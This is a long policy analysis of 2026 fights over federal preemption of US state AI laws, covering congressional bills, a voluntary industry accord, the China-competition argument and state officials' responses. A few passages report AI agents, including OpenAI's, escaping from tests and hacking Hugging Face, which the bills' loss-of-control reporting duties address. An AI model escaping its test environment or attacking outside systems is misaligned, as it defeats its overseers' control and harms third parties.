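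The White House has promised to spare state laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and the drafters also had to respect the exceptions in the December order. Some of the laws covered by these assurances are also ones the White House might want to preempt. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, for example, protects consumers, but a company could easily call the duties it imposes an undue burden.

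The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes some federal protections, notably for children, including age checks and limits on collecting their data. For frontier models, it recommends that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity" to understand what the models can do, partly by consulting their developers. This would build expertise inside the government but would not require developers to publish or report anything, so a state that gave up a law like SB 53 in exchange would lose more than it gained.

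Republicans had not agreed on what a national rule should contain. Two days before the framework came out, Blackburn released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It largely followed the administration's priorities, but Alston & Bird found notable differences on copyright and developers' liability. Blackburn also wanted to repeal Section 230, the liability shield for online services.

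### The House draft of June 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state AI laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On June 4, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

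Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal duties, most of them closely modeled on the state laws on frontier developers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire a federally licensed auditor every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires. Smaller frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents, as in California. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

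In return, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), as published in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before releasing a model, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Once a model is released, states could regulate how companies distribute, sell and use AI products. They could also keep applying their general laws.

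Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes an explanatory document from Trahan's office. Among the laws the draft would preempt, the document lists California's training data law (AB 2013) and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. It describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish between that and preemption, and in either case the states could no longer enforce their own versions.

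States would share in enforcing the federal law. A state attorney general could opt in to receive audit reports and sue developers for the federal penalties. The state would normally have to notify the US attorney general first, who could join the case. A state could not start a case over a violation while a federal suit against the developer for the same violation was pending. States could therefore enforce the law even if an administration had little interest in doing so.

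The line between development and deployment would be hard to apply in practice. In the Future of Privacy Forum's example, a state could probably still control how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but requiring the company to train or test the model differently before release might count as regulating development. The same question arises for parts of a single statute. California could argue that SB 53's duty to report incidents survives for models already on the market, because those incidents happen after deployment. Minnesota's "nudify" ban would probably survive, since it restricts what tools companies make available.

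The preemption clause and the audit section would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If they lapsed, a state that had not repealed its old law could probably enforce it again.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the draft would turn a floor under state regulation into "a federal ceiling". Congress often sets a minimum standard and lets states go further. A minimum standard for AI would give every American some protection but would not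 give developers the single national rule that supporters of preemption want.

### The narrower bill of July 2026

On July 23 the same six members introduced part of the draft as a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the bill as part of the broader Great American AI Act in its statement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

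*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a much narrower preemption clause than the June draft. It replaces the general test of "development" with three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and reports of safety incidents. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. They could still pass general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. AB 2013 would probably survive this version, because it does not concern catastrophic risk. But the clause has no expiry date, so it would restrict states for longer than the June draft would.

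The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. California could still argue that its obligations are not "new" under the clause, since SB 53 took effect before the federal bill existed. A judge would probably disagree, because the clause also stops states from enforcing such laws, which makes little sense unless it covers existing ones.

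The federal duties increase with a company's size:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a public safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

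The bill is stronger than California's law, SB 53, in one respect, because it would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, but the bill probably would have.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable if the secretary made a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day for each violation. California may want a similar power, judging by the recommendations Newsom released in November. Emergency shutdowns are not on the bill's list of subjects states could not regulate, so California might still be able to order them, though a judge could find that a state order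 obstructed the federal system. The list does include independent testing, which Newsom's recommendations would make mandatory.

The bill uses the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 training operations, so it would also leave out most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. According to the summary from Trahan's office, a new Commerce Department official could raise the threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. The bar on state incident reporting applies to any "AI model", while the federal reporting duty covers only models above the threshold. A state might therefore be unable to require reports about a model below the threshold, even if no federal rule covered it.

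Supporters welcomed the changes. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI, had been concerned about the June draft but praised the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced.

### Why Congress has not passed a bill

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September, and no committee vote since then is known.

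The Senate seemed more likely to act. In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the bill under negotiation there the most likely route to legislation that year. The negotiators were Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Developers would have had a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could have challenged those decisions in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The senators published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws were at risk. The negotiators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

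By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could now take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Agreement is difficult partly because the two parties want different things from the same bill. Many Republicans want to replace state rules with lighter ones. Democrats have little reason to give up laws their states already have unless the federal duties are at least as strong. Trump made a compromise harder. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that he still opposed regulation, so a Republican senator who voted for a strong duty of care risked a dispute with the president.

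Child safety is an obvious subject for a bargain over preemption, because both parties want to act on it and many state laws already address it. The White House framework combined child safety with preemption. But the two competed for time in the Senate, where Cruz cancelled a committee session on the AI bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. No agreement to exchange federal child safety rules for preemption is publicly known.

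Narrower bills have sometimes done better. Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that the Senate passed one in January that would let victims of fake sexual images sue the people who make or share them. That bill would help a sympathetic group without taking away states' power over AI companies.

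The main proposals stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules it would add | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years, later five | None | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| White House framework | Laws on AI development or with "undue burdens" | Child protection, among others | A recommendation to Congress |
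| Blackburn's draft | Not settled; it broadly follows the White House's priorities | Stricter liability and copyright terms under discussion | Discussion draft |
| Great American AI Act | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Rules on catastrophic risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | In House committees since July 23 |
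| Senate negotiators' bill | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | A duty of care and a power to block models | No public text; talks stalled in September |

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If one passes, it would give the AI Litigation Task Force its first express federal clause to cite against a state law.

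### The voluntary accord

While Congress negotiated, the administration relied on promises from AI companies. In early June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which some frontier developers share models with federal agencies before release so the agencies can assess cybersecurity and national security risks.

The September 29 accord added promises about the companies' own safety controls and outside evaluation. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The first firm deadlines came on December 3. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum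 standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Published descriptions of the accord and these deadlines do not mention state AI laws. The closest is the accord's vague reference to future "laws or regulations", which includes no request that any state defer to federal rules.

A clause about state law would have had no legal effect anyway, because companies' promises to the White House are not federal law. The president's agreements in the Holocaust-era insurance case did override a state law, but they were with foreign governments. The companies' promises also don't conflict with state law in practice, because a company can hire the auditor it promised Trump and still send California the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

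The accord could indirectly affect a lawsuit, because a company that has already hired an auditor would struggle to persuade a judge that Illinois's yearly audit is a clearly excessive burden on commerce. Its lawyers might reply that the requirement adds little benefit if the audits are happening anyway. Illinois would have a good answer, since a company can drop a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient but can be penalized for skipping a required one.

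## The argument that competition with China requires one national rule

The administration's main political argument against state AI laws is that they could cost the United States its lead over China. In the opening section of the December order, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win it American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The argument has four premises:

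1. Leadership in AI matters for American security and prosperity.
2. The lead over China is narrow enough to lose.
3. Differing state laws slow American developers down.
4. A single federal rule would slow them less.

Supporters conclude that a national rule should override state laws. The administration goes further and wants to remove the state laws it considers worst before Congress has written that rule.

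Three days before he signed the order, Trump wrote on social media that a company can't "get 50 Approvals every time they want to do something", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He’ll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025). The post also claimed that the United States is "beating ALL COUNTRIES" but that this "won't last long" if fifty states, "many of them bad actors", take part in approvals, according to Built In's *Trump’s Bid to Wipe Out State AI Laws Could Impact Your Job*. At the signing he told reporters that "there's only going to be one winner". He added that China's central government gives its companies a single place to go for approval, according to *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulation* (2025), an Associated Press story published by the radio station AM 920 The Answer.

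Business groups make the same argument but put more emphasis on cost. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a growing patchwork of state rules would "undermine the nation's innovation and leadership in the technology sector". *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune, argues that American founders waste engineering talent on "contradictory compliance regimes" while Chinese companies work under one national framework.

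### How far ahead American models are

Few people in this dispute deny that AI leadership matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from outside experts, also treats national competitiveness as a goal. Trump's claim that there will be only one winner is much stronger, and model releases so far don't support it, because developers in both countries have repeatedly matched the leader within months. The claim could still turn out to be right if AI systems take over much of AI research, because a small lead might then grow instead of disappearing.

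The best recent estimate of the gap is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. Raschka calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a company keeps a proprietary model on its own servers. Kimi scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Raschka measured the gap from the first publicly available proprietary model to reach that score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, from the beginning of September. The leader in December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

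The 93-day figure depends partly on when it was calculated. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, published the weights on November 4, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, so a Chinese model had reached that level after about 52 days. On a different index from the same testing company, Kimi ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 at launch, and only one American model, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked higher.

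Raschka's method probably makes the gap look a little too short. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the best available score rises in jumps. An American lab may have passed Kimi's level some time before releasing a model that showed it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines fitted to each country's scores.

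CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind US models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent on a public set of difficult science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, and because CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results.

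The research group Epoch AI has compared US and Chinese models since 2023. It also tracks the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. One of its estimates, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers hacking ability alone.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | From 2023, with models up to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
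| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and proprietary models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Open-weight and proprietary models, hacking ability only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

The table's rows use different tests and compare different groups of models, so they don't show that the lead shrank from seven months to three. The gap also varies by skill. When Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, it said the model was comparable to the best American ones (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). British and American government testers then examined its hacking ability, partly by checking whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (UK AISI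 and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

These estimates cover only publicly available models. As Raschka pointed out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Test scores also don't measure how many customers a country's companies can serve or how many new models they can afford to train, both of which depend on computing power. The United States has a large advantage in computing power. It received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power added since 2022, while China received about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

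The United States leads China in AI models, probably by three to eight months, which is narrow enough to lose. But the lead was just as narrow before any state regulated frontier developers. Epoch AI's seven-month average and four-month minimum come almost entirely from the years before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

The Republican chairs of two House committees gave other explanations for China's progress in a November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that much of that progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They also blamed government support for Chinese developers and the lack of a competitive American open-weight model. The five headings of their recommendations include building American open models and punishing illicit extraction, but none mentions state AI laws. If the chairs are right about extraction, a company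 that copies American models will stay close behind them regardless of what California requires.

### Approvals and the cost of compliance

No state law discussed in this dispute requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes California's and New York's frontier laws as "transparency-centered". The laws on chatbots, training data and automated decisions impose duties or prohibitions that a state enforces afterwards. The Senate negotiators' bill came closer to an approval requirement, since it would have let the federal government block unsafe models.

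A law can delay a release even if it doesn't require approval, because a developer that must publish a report alongside a new model has to finish the report first. But only one of the three frontier laws, California's, was in force in 2026, so conflicts between them cannot have slowed companies down yet, except through the time spent preparing for 2027.

Estimates of the cost of state AI laws are scarce, and the two best known are about other kinds of law. Crenshaw cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a research group, that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in economic output. Nobody can check the projection because, before the act took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law that should cost less.

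California commissioned the other estimate when it was writing new privacy rules, some of which let consumers opt out of automated decisions. Economists at a consulting firm and California State University prepared it, according to AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*. A post of the same name on the forum LessWrong, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, gives the breakdown:

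| Part of the rules | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $2.0 billion | $308 million to $615 million |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125 million to $250 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | No estimate |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31 million to $62 million |

The total for the first year is about $3.4 billion, mostly for cybersecurity. The rules on automated decisions and risk assessments account for just over $1 billion, falling to between about $160 million and $310 million a year later. The LessWrong post criticises the economists for averaging low, medium and high scenarios instead of giving a best guess and an upper bound, so these figures are rough.

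More importantly for the argument about China, these costs fall largely on employers, lenders and other businesses that use automated systems. They matter to the economy and might reduce demand for AI products, but they do little to slow the few companies that compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot to build the best models.

No estimate of what the frontier laws cost those companies has come to light. The cost is probably small relative to their size. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company just over that threshold that spent a hypothetical $5 million a year on compliance would use about 1 percent of its revenue. The time safety researchers spend writing the reports may be a larger burden, but it is harder to put a dollar figure on.

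In the order, Trump said the patchwork was especially hard on start-ups. Most of them are exempt from the frontier laws, but Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a group that represents start-ups, argues that they still feel the effects because they build their products on the largest models. A large developer could pass on its costs in higher prices or demand new contract terms. That is plausible, but laws that have a small effect on a large developer are unlikely to hurt its customers severely. The complaint is stronger against laws that apply to start-ups directly, such as California's rules on training data and companion chatbots.

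### China's own rules, and Chinese products in American states

Trump describes Chinese companies going to one place for approval, which American developers do not need. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, this requirement covers most chatbots. The service must also uphold "core socialist values", so developers have to test their models for politically forbidden answers. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Companies usually apply first to a provincial office of the internet regulator, so Trump's description of one place somewhat simplifies the process.

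Supporters of a national rule can accept all this. The Fortune article concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation" and argues that Chinese companies benefit from having rules "that don't change at state lines". The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the argument. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under rules stricter than any American state's, which suggests that regulation has a modest effect on the race compared with chips, talent and money. They might have done better under lighter rules. The Chinese rules also exempt research and services not open to the public in mainland China, so a company can develop a model and sell it abroad without waiting for the regulator.

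State laws can apply to Chinese companies too. California's training data and chatbot laws, for example, apply to products offered to Californians wherever the developer is based, so overriding them would remove obligations from Chinese developers as well as American ones. But a state may struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets, and the developer of an open-weight model has little control over how people use it once they have downloaded it.

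The administration could make a better case on the frontier laws than it has. All three laws apply only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, while Moonshot used about 4 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba about 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max. Some of these estimates are speculative, and they are for models from 2025. Newer Chinese models may have used more. If the estimates are roughly right, the frontier laws covered xAI but not two of its main Chinese competitors. A federal rule would not necessarily change this, since the FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold.

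### Whether safeguards help or hurt in the race

Defenders of state laws argue that weak safeguards are a security problem. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model, and California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they protect their models. That requirement would not stop the extraction the House chairs described if competitors do it through ordinary use, by sending a model many questions and training on the answers. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee good security, but it can help outsiders notice when a company has promised very little.

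A country can lead in AI and still be vulnerable to models a few months behind. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users. A faster American industry might produce better defences, but its lead did not prevent a cheaper model from finding these attacks, and state transparency laws would not have prevented it either.

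The California report claims that good safety standards could strengthen competitiveness. Customers may prefer a product whose maker can show how it was tested, particularly if they distrust Chinese software. There is some reason to doubt this, because the House chairs found that American businesses were already using Chinese models widely for their price, performance and ease of adaptation. For those businesses, a published safety framework evidently did not outweigh a lower price.

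### Future laws and conflicting definitions

Supporters of preemption have a stronger argument about laws states have not yet passed. a16z objects that some proposed laws would put significant costs on developers elsewhere, "often with unclear in-state benefits". A company planning a model that will take a year to build has to consider what the rules might be when the model is finished. Newsom's November recommendations, which include mandatory testing and emergency shutdowns, show that new rules are a real possibility.

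However, most bills fail, and the strictest fail most often. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the international security research institute CSIS, examined frontier AI legislation through June 2026. It found that the most demanding state proposals had "failed to gain traction", while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. It also found that four measures for frontier developers recur in American and foreign proposals. As long as states keep copying one another, each additional frontier law adds less work for developers than the one before.

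That is not true of laws on automated decisions, where states use different definitions for similar products. Texas's law depends on intent, Illinois's on effects, and Colorado's on whether the technology materially influences a decision. A company that sells hiring software in all three states can usually comply by following the strictest rule on each point, but its lawyers first have to work out which products each law covers and which rule is strictest. That legal work could take up a considerable share of a small company's budget.

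A single federal definition would save that work, but a company's total burden would depend on what else the federal law required. The June House draft, for example, would have required audits twice as often as the strictest state law. Congress is closest to agreement on frontier models, where state laws already resemble one another. The FRONTIER Act would leave the conflicting rules on hiring software in place.

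### One national rule, or no rule until Congress acts

The case for a single national standard is fairly good, though the threat from China adds less to it than supporters suggest. Developers sell the same models across the country, and some of their risks cross state borders. People who want strict regulation can accept this argument as easily as people who want very little, because it is about who should write the rules, not what the rules should require.

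The argument for a national standard does not justify removing state laws before that standard exists. A successful lawsuit against SB 53 would leave the companies it covers with no safety disclosure rule in 2026. EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) criticized the order for setting no specific AI policy beyond general goals such as removing barriers. Two of the argument's premises compare fifty rules with one, so they do not support having none. Anyone who wants no rules has to show that the state laws do more harm than good, whether or not they differ.

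Lawsuits are also a poor way to make the rules uniform. A court that strikes down one state's law leaves every other state's in force, and an order that one company wins may not cover its competitors, as may now be the case in Minnesota. A final judgment can easily take longer than the American lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Removing state laws first could delay the national rule. Companies that face several state laws have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for uniformity, and Democrats can offer to support a uniform rule in return for those duties. If the state laws were gone, the industry would have less to gain from a federal bill. Supporters might answer that the threat of lawsuits could make states and their allies in Congress more willing to compromise. However, a year of threats had not produced a federal statute by early December 2026.

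Congress may take years, so there is still a case for acting early against a law that is doing serious damage. That case depends on evidence about the particular law. The Commerce Department's list was the obvious place to present such evidence, but the department never published the list.

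## How states, companies and advocates responded

Most state officials who responded publicly to the threats rejected them, including several prominent Republicans. Legislatures were more divided, with AI bills stalling in some Republican-led states in early 2026 while Democratic-led states continued to pass them. The White House probably helped stall some bills, most clearly in Utah, but much of the apparent retreat elsewhere has other explanations.

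### Attorneys general

State attorneys general would have to defend their states' AI laws against a federal lawsuit, and many of them opposed preemption long before the December order. In May 2025, 40 of them wrote to Congress against the moratorium. Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, a Republican and one of the leaders, said that state and federal efforts combined had been "barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech" (Tennessee Attorney General, 2025).

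On November 25, 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders again. The White House was then circulating its draft order, and Trump wanted Congress to add a ban on state AI laws to the defence bill. The National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter, lists signers from 32 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories. They argued that broad preemption would stop states from responding quickly to new risks, and pointed to existing state laws on deepfakes, deceptive election material and rents set by algorithm. They also warned about "delusional generative AI outputs" that endanger users' mental health, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). They asked Congress to work with the states on federal regulation, which they did not oppose as such.

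Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* names the 18 states that did not sign. Some of them, including Colorado, opposed preemption separately. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Colorado's attorney general conceded that the best framework "would, in most areas, preempt state authority", as long as the federal standards were effective and state attorneys general could enforce them. He objected to removing state laws before those standards existed. He and the White House therefore disagreed less about the final arrangement than about what should happen in the meantime.

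Six days after Trump signed the order, 23 attorneys general wrote to the FCC, which had asked about state limits on AI in its September inquiry. Two of them were Republicans, according to *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (VanDruff and Gorecki, 2025). The 23 warned that courts would strike down any FCC declaration that it could preempt state AI laws. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, said of the order, "If Congress wants a national framework for AI, it should pass one."

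In the letter of September 24, 2026, attorneys general led by New York's Letitia James instead asked Congress to regulate AI, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, including the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) lists 24 states, one more than in its headline, and the attorneys general of Washington, D.C., and American Samoa also signed.

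The signers asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations of incidents, and international cooperation to pace AI development. Published accounts of the letter do not mention a threat to sue states, so it was probably not a reply to one. The signers did want any federal law to prohibit preemption of state laws and to give state officials full authority to enforce the federal rules, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

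Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison highlighted that demand at the top of his announcement, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). He had a particular reason to care, since the Justice Department had recently sided with xAI against Minnesota's "nudify" ban. Weiser also signed for Colorado, endorsing a firmer position than the one in his own letter.

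The September group was less bipartisan than the one in November 2025. Eleven states with Republican attorneys general had signed the earlier letter, and none of them signed this one. The only Republican in the September group was Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. The eleven may have objected to the scale of the new federal regulation or to slowing AI by international agreement, so their absence does not necessarily mean they now supported preemption.

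Republicans were also worried about the incidents. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, had demanded in a letter that OpenAI preserve its records and stop certain high-risk cybersecurity tests, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). Drummond signed that letter too.

### Governors

Newsom and Pritzker criticised Trump on September 18, 2026, four days after he called the danger from AI a hoax. Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluation of AI models, emergency shutdowns and wider reporting of incidents. His office said Trump and Congress were "asleep at the wheel". Pritzker promoted his state's new audit law. He also mocked Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, saying Trump was "neither of those things".

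Curi (2026) pointed out in *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* that Newsom and Pritzker may both run for president, so they had something to gain from the argument. Newsom's order also showed that he had changed his mind. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that some of its measures, including the "kill switch", came from the bill he had vetoed in 2024. When he signed more AI laws on September 30, he said that "super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House" (Governor of California).

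California's policy will probably continue after Newsom leaves office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature from January on safety standards, independent checks and "real shutdown authority", according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, has been nearly as critical of federal preemption as the Democrats. After Trump signed his executive order in December 2025, DeSantis told an audience at Florida Atlantic University that "an executive order can't block states" and that only Congress could preempt their laws (Fox Business, *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*). In June 2026, after reports that the White House and its allies in Congress were trying to revive preemption, he said that reviving it without a wider federal framework would be an "amnesty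 for Big Tech" (Washington Examiner, *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*). He still wanted controls on AI in September (Turner, 2026, *Trump says he’s the only ‘guardrail’ needed for AI data centers*).

DeSantis met more resistance from his own legislature than from Washington. The Florida House would not take up his "AI Bill of Rights" in March, so he called a special session for late April to revive it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026). There is no sign that the bill became law. Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026) reported that even Donalds, the candidate Trump supported to succeed DeSantis, disagreed with the president about who should regulate AI.

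Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also defended the states' power to regulate AI. He saw no contradiction between using AI to benefit people and regulating it so that companies "don't destroy humankind". But the clearest example of a bill that failed after the White House objected came from Utah.

### The Utah frontier bill

Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican who used to work for Google, introduced Utah's HB 286 in early 2026. The bill resembled California's SB 53. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, report certain incidents to the state, and protect employees who raised concerns. It used SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations and capped penalties at $1 million. A House committee approved it unanimously.

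White House officials then spoke to Fiefia several times over two weeks and urged him to drop the bill, without suggesting changes that would make it acceptable, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). On February 12 they put their opposition in a one-sentence memo, the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's "AI Agenda", but gives no legal argument. The White House addressed the memo to the state Senate's Republican majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

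Mike McKell, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station, reported on the dispute. Days after the memo, Utah's House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside during a floor debate, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). The Next Web reports that the bill died in the Senate, but Utah Public Radio's account is more specific.

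The timing strongly suggests that the White House influenced the result, though some Utah Republicans had their own objections. Fiefia later ran for the state Senate against an incumbent who had helped to stop the bill and who reportedly said the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". News From The States reported that other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes still advanced.

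The memo did not threaten to sue Utah or withhold money. Federal officials could instead rely on influence within their own party, which would not work on a Democratic legislature.

It also drew political criticism. Because the bill included protections for children, an opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking the promise that had made the December order acceptable to many Trump voters. Supporters of AI safety rules put up billboards in Utah attacking David Sacks, according to Axios. The more than 50 Republican lawmakers from 22 states who wrote to Trump on March 3 also cited the order's exception for child safety, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

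### Whether the threat deterred legislation

AI bills also failed in Republican-led states other than Utah. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026), published on the day the Commerce list was due, found that such states were failing to advance AI legislation while the White House pressed for a national standard. In Florida, however, the House speaker already preferred federal rules.

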